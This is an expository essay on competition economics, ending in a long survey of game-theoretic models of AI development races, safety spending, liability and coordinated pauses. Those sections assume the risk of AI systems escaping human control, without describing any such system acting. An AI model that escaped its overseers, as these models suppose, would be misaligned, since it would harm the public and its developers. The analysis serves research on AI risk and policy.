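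Alexander's argument still applies to farmers who act on conscience alone, because unselfishness is also a value that competition can remove unless the rules protect it. A farmer who uses a filter earns $300 less than a neighbor who doesn't. If both own their part of the lake, the farmer with the filter can carry on. If they have to bid for a lease each year, the neighbor can offer $300 more in rent, and the farmer with the filter will eventually lose the lease.

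### Alexander's later view

Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020) gives competition a more useful role than his essay on Moloch did, though it doesn't answer his critics directly. "Slack", a term he takes from Mowshowitz, means freedom from competitive pressure. He now thinks the best results usually lie between total competition and none.

He imagines blind animals that can evolve an eye only by acquiring three parts, one at a time. A complete eye is a huge advantage, but one or two parts are useless, and each part makes the animal need 1% more food. If the fittest animal always wins, animals with only the first part die out and eyes never appear. If survival depends partly on luck, some animals may keep the first part long enough for their descendants to acquire the rest. With no competition at all, eyes might appear but would not spread.

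A researcher whose job is reviewed every year faces a similar problem, because five fashionable papers will look better than the first third of an important project. The researcher can't ignore the review, but a university can remove that pressure by offering tenure, and universities compete with one another for good researchers. Alexander argues that in this way, competition between groups can favor groups that limit competition among their own members. A company that lets its departments fight each other may lose to one whose departments cooperate. His example is the American retailer Sears, which did badly after its chief executive reorganized it into departments that had to trade with one another.

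Monopolies can have slack too. Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor. Xerox developed much of the modern personal computer while it dominated photocopying, though it failed to bring the computer to market first. These examples show that slack sometimes helps, but it is easy to find comfortable monopolies that did nothing with it. Alexander says he doesn't know whether countries with strict antitrust laws do better or worse in the long run.

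The new essay leaves one part of the old problem unsolved. Universities can protect researchers, and countries can protect universities, but no higher body can protect countries. If competition between countries rewards the wrong things, no outer competition can correct it.

### Does innovation peak at a moderate level of competition?

Economists have looked for a middle point of this kind in data on innovation. The theory begins with two firms whose technology is equally good. Suppose that when competition is mild, they earn 5 each, while a firm that got ahead would earn 10, so innovating is worth an extra 5. When competition is fierce, equal firms undercut each other and earn 1 each. A firm that got ahead would still earn 10, so innovating is now worth an extra 9. More competition therefore gives these firms a stronger reason to innovate.

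Fierce competition can instead discourage a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing. Catching up would earn it 5 under mild competition but only 1 under fierce competition, so it may not try. Fierce competition also pushes equal firms to get ahead of each other, which leaves more industries with a leader and a discouraged follower. As competition increases, innovation can therefore rise at first and then fall, forming an upside-down U.

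Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) tested this theory in *Competition and Innovation*, using data on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They counted the firms' American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital, so an industry without excess profits scores 1. Patenting rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, or a margin of about 5%, and fell beyond that.

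Cause and effect could run the other way, because a successful invention raises profits and so makes an industry look less competitive. To address this, the researchers used policy changes that had altered competition, such as privatizations under Margaret Thatcher and the creation of the European single market, and the curve kept the same shape.

Later studies have not found the same curve everywhere. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition*, reanalyzed the same data and found a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a special court for patent appeals. Before the break, more competition went with more innovation, but afterward there was no clear relationship. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, studied American manufacturers and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose. Hashmi suggests that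 British rivals may have been closer to one another in technology. That would fit the theory, but not the idea that competition starts to reduce innovation at the same point everywhere.

The theory found stronger support in a laboratory, where experimenters can decide who is behind. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues report that more competition led evenly matched participants to invest more in research and those who had fallen behind to invest less. Both effects therefore seem real, but the point at which one outweighs the other depends on the industry, so a margin of 5% is not a general boundary between healthy and harmful competition. Patents also don't measure whether society wanted more innovation, and a decline in patenting would be no loss if the race was already wasteful.

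### Is intensity a criterion of its own?

Intense competition can be good or bad, as the two English hospital reforms show. Stronger competition makes rivals follow the reward more closely and leaves them less money for anything else, which is beneficial if the reward matches what people need but dangerous otherwise.

A small mismatch can therefore be harmless for years and become serious when margins shrink. The factory owner with a 10% margin bought filters that no customer asked for, and a regulator might have concluded that the industry needed no rule. If new rivals then push the margin down to 1%, the owner gives up the filters, even though nobody's values have changed and clean air earned the owner nothing before either.

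Intense competition can also leave rivals less time to wait for a reward. A safer design might win customers in ten years, when its record becomes known, but a firm that makes a 1% profit may not last that long. Investors can solve this by lending the firm money, as they do for inventors whose products are years from sale. But they have to believe that the customers will come, which a firm can seldom prove in advance.

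## Do AI companies move faster than they would under a common rule?

A carmaker that spends an extra year on safety may lose some customers, but it will still have a market to sell in. Companies that build the most capable AI systems may have more to lose by waiting. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) list several ways an early lead could grow. Users' questions and corrections help a company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with a better model can use it to write code for the next one. Customers who have taught an AI assistant their habits may not want to start again with another. If these effects are strong, the reward for being first could be much larger than in most consumer markets.

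The danger is different too. An AI system that escaped human control could harm everyone, including rival companies and people who had never used it, whereas a car with bad brakes harms its passengers and whoever is in the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is widespread, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. In ordinary product development, a safety test mainly takes time and money. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a safety test in a race to build AI that matches people at most mental work also helps determine whether the winner gains something valuable or causes a disaster.

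Several economists have modeled this race and compared it with what the companies would do if they could decide together. Their models show which assumptions would make companies go too fast, and by how much, but do not measure how fast real companies move.

### An early model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

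Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(e·n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and have a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the teams mind losing only half as much, two teams take every precaution, while five still have a 60% chance of disaster.

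The race is more dangerous when teams know more. In the example with two teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own ability, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble.

More teams usually mean more danger. But if teams know only their own ability, and ability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

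### What is a month of delay worth?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams trade safety for a better chance of winning, but the model doesn't include how long the race takes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how many months a race would take and how many the same companies would take under a common rule.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies go through it at the same time. Each uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and making its models more capable. The larger the share for capability research, the sooner the period ends.

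Any lab can cause a catastrophe along the way, which would destroy what every lab stands to gain. Gan measures this danger by cumulative hazard, H, the sum of the monthly risk over the whole period. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 corresponds to 75%.

Slowing down has two opposite effects on H. Safety researchers have more time to learn, and what they learn protects all later models. A year of their work cuts the danger at each later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But the labs are also exposed for longer to models that are already dangerous. When the labs race, one more month lowers H by about 0.108 through learning and raises it by about 0.026 through exposure. The net reduction is about 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month and calls the value of a month, V. V gets smaller as the labs slow down, because there is less danger left to remove.

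A lab's payoff is

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Πp + B)

Here T is the month in which the lab finishes, and r is the fraction of its payoff the lab loses for each month it waits. Π is a commercial prize that only one lab wins, p is this lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without the prize.

The labs compete for the prize in a contest like the raffles and patent races described earlier, but with arrival dates in place of tickets. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. If κ is 0, a lead doesn't change the odds, and the prize is a pure lottery.

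Now suppose one of N level labs considers finishing a month later. If all the labs did this, H would fall by V. But each lab causes only one Nth of the danger, so H falls by V/N. In return, the lab loses a fraction r of its payoff by waiting, and it becomes less likely to win the prize. Its chance was 1/N, and a month of delay lowers it by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the lab's expected winnings, Π/N + B, gives the loss as a fraction of the payoff:

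κ(N − 1)π/N

where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. The lab accepts the delay if the safety gain is at least as large as both losses:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs finish a month later together. H falls by the full V, and nobody's chance of the prize changes. The hurdle is then only

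V ≥ r

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With these values, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third. The common-rule hurdle is 0.25% a month. The racing hurdle is 3 × 0.25% (0.75%) plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 (7.5%), or about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.5 points from the external effect, since each lab counts only a third of the danger it causes, and 7.5 points from the contest.

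A racing lab would therefore turn down a month of delay that lowered the hazard by 5%. If the three labs could decide together, they would accept the same delay even if it lowered the hazard by only 0.25%.

### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan finds the pace in each case by looking for the speed at which the value of a month falls to the hurdle. The table shows the results, along with a case in which the labs still compete for the prize but each counts all the danger that its own research adds. In that case, his formula for arrival dates puts arrival at about 37 months.

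| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts a third of the danger | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

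A research share of 0.06% still leaves labs with a lot of computing power for research, because Gan assumes that their total doubles every six months however they use it. After 69 months they have nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start, so 0.06% of it is more than racing labs use at first, when they devote half their computing power to research. If a rule could delay the end by at most 12 months, the best one would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

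The share of the reduction from 75% to 6% that is due to the contest depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the whole reduction. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that lowers it to 6%. That second step is 39% of the whole reduction.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The hurdle is 0.25% under a common rule. The contest makes it 11 times as high and ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples it, so together they make it 33 times as high. Whichever force is removed first accounts for the larger part of the reduction. Gan also reports the average of the two orders, 65%, but neither order is more correct.

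Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one lab adopts the 0.06% share alone, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Requiring more safety work also helps much less without a common rule on speed. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would put all the rest into capability research. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed. Gan draws the same conclusion about safety audits that don't limit speed, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, which a later section discusses.

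### Why publishing everything would slow the race

Gan also finds that, even without a common rule, labs would slow to the pace they would keep under one if they all published every finding immediately. This seems backward, since shared knowledge usually speeds up research.

When three labs keep their findings private, extra research brings a lab's own finish forward by, say, a month, while the lab counts only a third of the danger this adds. When all three share everything, the same research brings everyone's finish forward by a third of a month. Each lab still counts a third of the danger, but it now gets only a third of the time saved, so it weighs the two as the three labs together would. No lab can get ahead of the others either, so the contest disappears. The hurdle is therefore r, the same as under a common rule.

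In most industries, this would be an argument against publication, because companies that can't profit from their discoveries do too little research. Here, doing less research is useful because the labs were doing too much.

The result holds only if publication is complete and immediate. A lab that published six months late would have a six-month lead, and secret research would bring back part of the contest. Gan also mentions that foreign rivals could read the findings. His model covers loss of control over AI but not deliberate misuse, which publication might make easier. The model shows how publication would change the labs' incentives, which is only one part of the case for or against publishing.

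### How far can one trust these numbers?

Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He then chose the value of κ, which measures how strongly the market rewards arriving early, that would make them do so, rather than estimating it. The danger at that speed makes a month of delay worth 8.3%, and impatience and the external effect explain only 0.75% of it. He attributes the rest to the contest because nothing else in the model could explain such a fast race. If real labs do move that fast, another explanation is that their leaders think the danger is much smaller than the model assumes.

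The 75% risk comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. At a 25% risk, a month of delay while racing is worth only 1.7%. Removing the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction in risk if it is done first and 20% if it is done second. At a 10% risk, a month of delay is worth 0.63%, less than the 0.75% hurdle without any contest, so labs would race even if being early did not improve their chance of winning the prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe of this kind, though Gan argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

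Lower estimates of the danger therefore weaken the case for a common rule less than they weaken the case for blaming the contest. A value of 0.63% a month is still above the common-rule hurdle of 0.25%, so the labs would gain by slowing down together.

The model also works poorly for fast takeoffs. If the race took less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make labs choose a 50% research share, because speeding up would cut the time spent with dangerous models by so much.

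The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it throughout. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their speed at any moment, and find that the threat of a later race can give both a reason to hold back now.

Gan's common rule is the one that is best for the labs as a group. Its most important omission is the effect on the public, which includes both AI's benefits to its users and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Counting the users' benefits would favor a faster pace. For example, if AI scientists would cure diseases, some people would die waiting for the cures.

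We can use his framework to calculate how harmful delay would have to be to justify the racing pace. Suppose each month of delay deprives society of a fraction d of everything that a catastrophe would destroy. The best pace for society is then the one at which V equals d. With a 75% risk, the racing pace would be right only if d were about 8.3%, which means losing more than 60% of everything at stake over a year's delay. With a 25% risk, it would be right if a year's delay meant losing about 18%. That is still a large loss if the stakes include the lives of everyone now living, but it is less absurd.

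### Does the number of companies matter?

In ordinary markets, more sellers usually means lower prices, though earlier examples showed that too many firms can enter an industry or a patent race. In Gan's model, more labs make the race faster and more dangerous:

| Number of labs | Hurdle, per month | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
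| 4 | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |

Each extra lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and makes each lab responsible for a smaller share of the total danger. The table assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down when a fourth competitor enters. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

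Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

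They also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms cut safety so much that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet they keep racing.

An example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if it works, and that every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, a firm with no rivals can expect to gain 40 and lose 60 by building AGI, a net loss of 20, so it would do better to stop. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, at the same risk, a firm that stays out still expects to lose 60. If it joins the race and has an even chance of being first, it expects to gain 20 and lose 60, a net loss of 40. Joining is better because it gives the firm a chance at the prize without making catastrophe more likely.

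Dziuda gives this explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy. It may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while building the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone eases the pressure to cut back on safety.

The critical number also affects what governments should do about computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can put more into both speed and safety. Above the critical number, the effect on safety reverses. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded race but increase it in a race between two or three companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those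 that remain.

The researchers also think a public project that puts safety before speed could be a safer way to reach AGI and lead private firms to be more careful.

These results give a reason to want fewer AI companies, and that reason did not apply in the earlier examples of markets. But fewer sellers could also charge more, as in the price war, and Gan's model does not include prices. Anyone using the model to argue for a merger would have to weigh a safer race against the loss to buyers.

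### Releasing a product too early

Choi and colleagues study a different decision. Two companies already have an AI product and must decide whether to release it now or test it first. Competition can make them release it too early or wait too long.

Suppose there is a 55% chance that the product has a serious flaw. Both companies use the same methods, so either both products have the flaw or neither does. In each of two periods, safe products earn 100 in total, which the companies share equally if they entered at the same time. If a flawed product is on the market, it causes harm, its makers pay 100 in total, and they withdraw it. A company that tests during the first period always finds the flaw if there is one. If only one company releases early and its product is safe, it keeps 80% of the market when the other arrives.

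The table shows each company's expected profit over both periods, with A's first.

| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 22.5, 22.5 | 9, 26 |
| A releases now | 26, 9 | 17.5, 17.5 |

If both test first, they sell only if the product is safe, so each has a 45% chance of earning 50, for an expected payoff of 22.5. If A alone releases now, it expects to lose 10 in the first period, because a gain of 100 is slightly less likely than a loss of 100. But it then has a 45% chance of earning 80 in the second period, which brings its expected total to 26. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both release now and expect 17.5 each instead of 22.5. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

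The first-mover advantage explains the result. When both products are safe, which happens 45% of the time, a head start is worth 30 more than an equal share of the market. The expected gain is therefore 13.5, which is more than the expected loss of 10 from an untested release.

If the early company kept only 70% of the market, the head start would be worth 9. Each company would then wait if it expected the other to wait, but would release early if it expected the other to do so, because the two would share the loss of 10. The game is then a stag hunt, in which both may release early only because each fears being left behind. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "FOMO", the fear of missing out. At 60%, the head start would be worth only 4.5, and both companies would test first.

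Similar technologies make a race more likely. If the two products had unrelated flaws, both would be safe only about 20% of the time. In many other cases, one company would have the only safe product and would win the whole market, even if it launched late. A head start would then be worth about 6 instead of 13.5, so the companies could avoid the race if each trusted the other to wait. Many AI products are built on a handful of large models, which suggests that their flaws are often related.

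This complicates the case for openness. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for models that anyone can download and adapt, because these weaken the leading companies' advantage. But products based on the same open model may also share its flaws. In this part of their model, similarity does no harm if there is no first-mover advantage at all, as with Gan's complete and immediate publication. Partial openness could reduce the advantage without removing it and also make products more alike, so it could help or harm overall.

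### Waiting for someone else to find out

Now suppose that tests are less reliable. The chance of a flaw, which again affects both products or neither, is 60%. A test misses it a quarter of the time, and a company that releases first keeps only 55% of the market. The expected profits become:

| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 6.9, 6.9 | 18, 2 |
| A releases now | 2, 18 | 10, 10 |

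If B releases its product, A learns whether its own is safe without releasing it. A then has a 40% chance of a safe product with 45% of the market, which is worth 18. Each company would therefore like the other to go first, so neither does. They would each earn 10 by releasing now, but they each end up with 6.9. This too is a prisoner's dilemma, except that cooperating means releasing early and defecting means waiting.

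Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. They find that as the chance of a flaw rises, the typical problem changes from a race to insufficient entry. The problem then disappears when the risk is so high that the companies would not release early even if they decided together. With a larger first-mover advantage, the change from a race to insufficient entry happens at a higher risk.

"Insufficient" here means too little for the companies' own joint profit. Whether it is also too little for society depends on how much harm a flawed product does. Suppose a safe product is worth another 100 per period to its users. Society then gains from an early release if a flawed product does less than about 237 of harm in total. If a flaw could cause a catastrophe, the companies' reluctance to go first would be good for society.

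### Making companies pay for harm

A court or a law can make companies count the harm they do to others. One might expect the right amount to be the whole harm, but Choi and colleagues show that it is less, because companies don't receive the whole benefit of a safe product either. If profit is 1, the users' additional gain is C and the total harm from a flawed product is D, the liability that aligns the companies' joint interest with society's is

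L = D/(1 + C)

For example, if a safe product brings in a profit of 100 and is worth another 100 to its users, the company receives half of the total benefit. It should then pay half of any harm, so if a flaw would do 1,000 of damage, its liability should be 500. The company's gains and losses are then both half of society's, so it makes the choice that is best for society. If it had to pay the full 1,000, it would delay or abandon some products that were worth the risk.

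The formula removes the conflict between the companies and the public, but the companies still race each other. In the example with a 55% chance of a flaw, companies pay 100, which is exactly what the formula requires if users gain 100 from a safe product and a flawed one does 200 of harm. The two companies still release too early, and society ends up with an expected 70 instead of 90.

In that example, raising the liability above about 131 would make both companies test first. But a company without rivals would then be too cautious with some products. Liability also works only if the company can pay. No company could pay for a disaster on the scale Gan has in mind, and there might be nobody left to sue it. Choi and colleagues conclude that governments may have to regulate risky releases directly, as the European Union's AI Act does.

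### Why the models disagree about waiting

In models by Gan, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and by Choi and colleagues, a reward for being first can make companies move sooner than they would if they decided together. This happens even though each company understands the danger and would accept more delay if its rivals did too.

Only Choi and colleagues find that competition can also make companies wait too long, because they assume that a company can withdraw a flawed product before it does more damage. A company may therefore wait to learn from a rival's early release. In Gan's model, and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a catastrophe ends the race for everybody, so a company can't let its rival take the risk and then learn from the result.

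The models also differ in who is harmed. In Choi and colleagues' model, when a flawed product does harm, its maker bears the loss and a rival that waited loses nothing, so waiting protects a company. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a catastrophe hits every firm, including any that held back. Firms may therefore race for something they expect to make them worse off, because holding back would still leave them exposed to their rivals' mistakes.

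The effect of a new competitor also depends on whether it brings its own resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more firms, so each has less to spend on safety. Gan gives every new lab its own computing power and always devotes 5% of it to safety, so his labs can become more dangerous only by going faster. A merger that combined two companies' chips would be closer to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, and a new company that built its own data centers would be closer to Gan's.

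Which model fits best may depend on the product. If a customer-service chatbot gives bad advice, the company can withdraw it within a day, and other companies can learn from the failure. The same company might also be training a system it could not be sure of switching off. Competition could then make the company too slow to release the chatbot and too quick to build the more dangerous system.

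## Could AI rivals stop together, or is each bound to race on?

In Gan's model, the labs would all gain by slowing down together. Whether they would keep an agreement to slow down depends on how each lab would act if it were sure its rivals had done so. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would speed up, so the agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, it would slow down too, so each lab needs only assurance that the others are slowing down.

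The stag hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3:

| | B waits for the stag | B chases a hare |
|---|---|---|
| A waits for the stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A chases a hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunters wait for the stag, or both chase hares, neither gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Both hunters prefer the stag, but one who waits risks ending up with nothing, so waiting is the better choice only if the chance that the other also waits is above 75%. They can therefore easily end up with hares.

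### How dangerous would AI have to be?

Suppose two companies can each build a very powerful AI or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one builds, its AI causes a disaster with probability p, and both companies get D, a large negative number. Otherwise the AI works, and the builder gets W while the other company gets L. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first AI matters.

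Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90. The table shows company A's expected payoff at two levels of danger. Company B faces the same payoffs.

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| A builds, B pauses | 5 | −10 |
| A pauses, B builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5%, A does better by building whether B builds or pauses, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it becomes a stag hunt. A still builds if B builds, because −18 is better than −26, but if B pauses, A prefers to pause too, because building alone would give it −10.

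The change comes at the point where a company that builds alone can expect to gain nothing:

(1 − p)W + pD = 0

Pausing together is stable when p is above

W/(W + |D|)

Here the threshold is 10/100, or 10%, because disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. It would be 50% if disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if disaster were 99 times as bad. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has argued in several essays that the AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

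The value of losing, L, does not appear in the formula. Nobody loses if both pause, so the common argument that a country or company must race because losing would be terrible overlooks that option. The fear of losing does change how sure each side must be that the other will pause. At a 20% risk, A gains 10 by pausing if B pauses and loses 8 by pausing if B builds, so A should pause if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing were as bad as disaster, A would lose 40 by pausing alone and would need to be 80% sure that B would pause.

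A also needs more assurance when the danger is only just above the threshold. At 11% danger, A would have to be 90% sure that B would pause, even if losing is scored at −10.

### What could change the game

Each company acts on its own estimates. If A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 5%, B will build even if it is certain that A has paused, so one optimistic company is enough to break the agreement. At 5%, the lower of the median estimates from surveys of AI researchers, a company meets the threshold for pausing only if it considers disaster more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. Someone who cares about all future generations may easily think it is. But an aging executive who hopes that AI will cure aging might value winning almost as much as survival.

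The example also ignores everyone except A and B. Suppose a third party might build the AI while they pause, at the same 20% risk, but A could be sure of beating it by starting now. Pausing then exposes A to a possible payoff of −26, while building alone still gives it −10. If the third party is more than 38% likely to build, A prefers to build even when B pauses, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement between two leading companies is therefore fragile if others are close behind.

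Restraint is much easier if each additional AI adds danger. In the example, a second builder adds none, because only the first AI matters. If each company's AI instead had an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, two builders would create a 36% chance. If both built, each could expect −32.4, which is worse than the −26 from standing aside. Each company would then pause whatever the other did, without needing penalties or assurance.

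### States that choose how fast to go

In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar threshold for two countries. In their model, one of the countries is certain to build AGI, and neither can prevent this. Each can only choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk.

The country that builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. A country that accelerates alone gains

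(0.5 − x)(A − B)

from its better chance of being first, and it pays c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of winning. Accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by 15, before counting the extra danger. If that danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, each accelerates whatever the other does. If the reduction is 20, each holds back provided the other does. In either case, a country whose rival has already accelerated follows, because it gains 15 and the danger is there anyway.

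The relevant prize for being first is therefore the gap between first and second place, A − B. Letting the second country share in the benefits would shrink this gap and could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even if AI itself were no safer.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI has some chance of arriving each round and the countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose that once AGI arrives, accelerating leaves a country 5 better off, even after subtracting 10 for the extra danger. If the chance of arrival is 2% a round, restraint is worthwhile if a careful country earns only about 0.1 more per round than a reckless one. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 5 more. Two countries that can cooperate while AGI seems distant may therefore stop cooperating as it gets close, which is when the danger is greatest.

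The report assumes that China and the United States see the same risks and rewards, but they might disagree about both. Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification because a country that suspects its rival of accelerating will accelerate too.

### When each company can see the other stop

So far, the rivals have made one choice or stuck to a fixed plan. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can react to each other. Both advance at the same speed, and a company that stops cannot start again. Each company's profit grows as its own technology improves and shrinks as its rival's does. While either company is advancing, a disaster could end the profits of both. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

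Suppose a year of progress raises a company's own profit by 50% and lowers its rival's by 25%. The danger starts at 5% a year and doubles every year. A company whose rival has stopped would keep going for 3.3 years, until the danger reached 50% a year, because until then the extra profit is worth the risk. Before that point, neither company can end the race by stopping, since the other would carry on and pull ahead.

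After 3.3 years, a company that stops knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. Neither company finds continuing worth the danger any longer, so both stop. This works without a treaty or penalty because each company can respond to the other immediately.

The companies still stop later than they would like. If both advance for another year, each gains 50% from its own progress and loses 25% to its rival's, for a net gain of 25%. If they decided together, they would therefore stop one year earlier, when the danger reached 25% a year. Continuing for the extra year raises the total chance of disaster from 25% to 48%.

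This example has only one possible stopping point, but Fudenberg and Koh find a range of them in other cases. The lower end of the range is the point where a company would stop if its rival had never developed the technology.

The good result depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing models remain dangerous, stopping saves a company only from the increase in danger, so a severe but steady risk gives it no reason to stop. Higher background risk can even prolong the race, because companies that expect to lose everything soon have less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect.

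### Slow news and distrust

Computer work is easier to hide than a missile test, so a company may not learn for months that its rival has stopped. During that time, the company that stopped falls behind, while its rival's work still endangers both. If companies take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though stopping may be one too. If they learn sooner, both eventually stop, but they overshoot because each wants the other to stop first. They overshoot by less when the delay is shorter.

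Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which, with time measured in years, the rate of disaster is 100% a year from the start, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. A company that races forever can expect the equivalent of 1.2 years of its current profit, while two companies that stop together can each expect 10 years' worth. If each company trusts the other to be rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only when it takes a company more than 15 years on average to detect that the other has stopped.

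Distrust makes the problem much harder. Suppose each company thinks there is only a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. A company can stop at once, expecting a rational rival to stop at the same moment. It can keep going until it sees that the rival has stopped. It can also stop first and hope that the rival follows when it finds out. The table gives the expected payoffs in years of current profit, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. Racing forever is worth 1.18 in every row.

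| Average time to notice a stop | Both stop at once, if both are rational | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

If news that a rival has stopped takes four years to arrive, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a rational company would rather stop on the agreed day. If the news takes one year, waiting for proof becomes the better choice. But if both companies wait, neither sees the other stop, and the joint stop fails. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both race until disaster. Stopping first becomes better than racing only when the news takes about seven months or less, because a rational rival will then follow soon enough.

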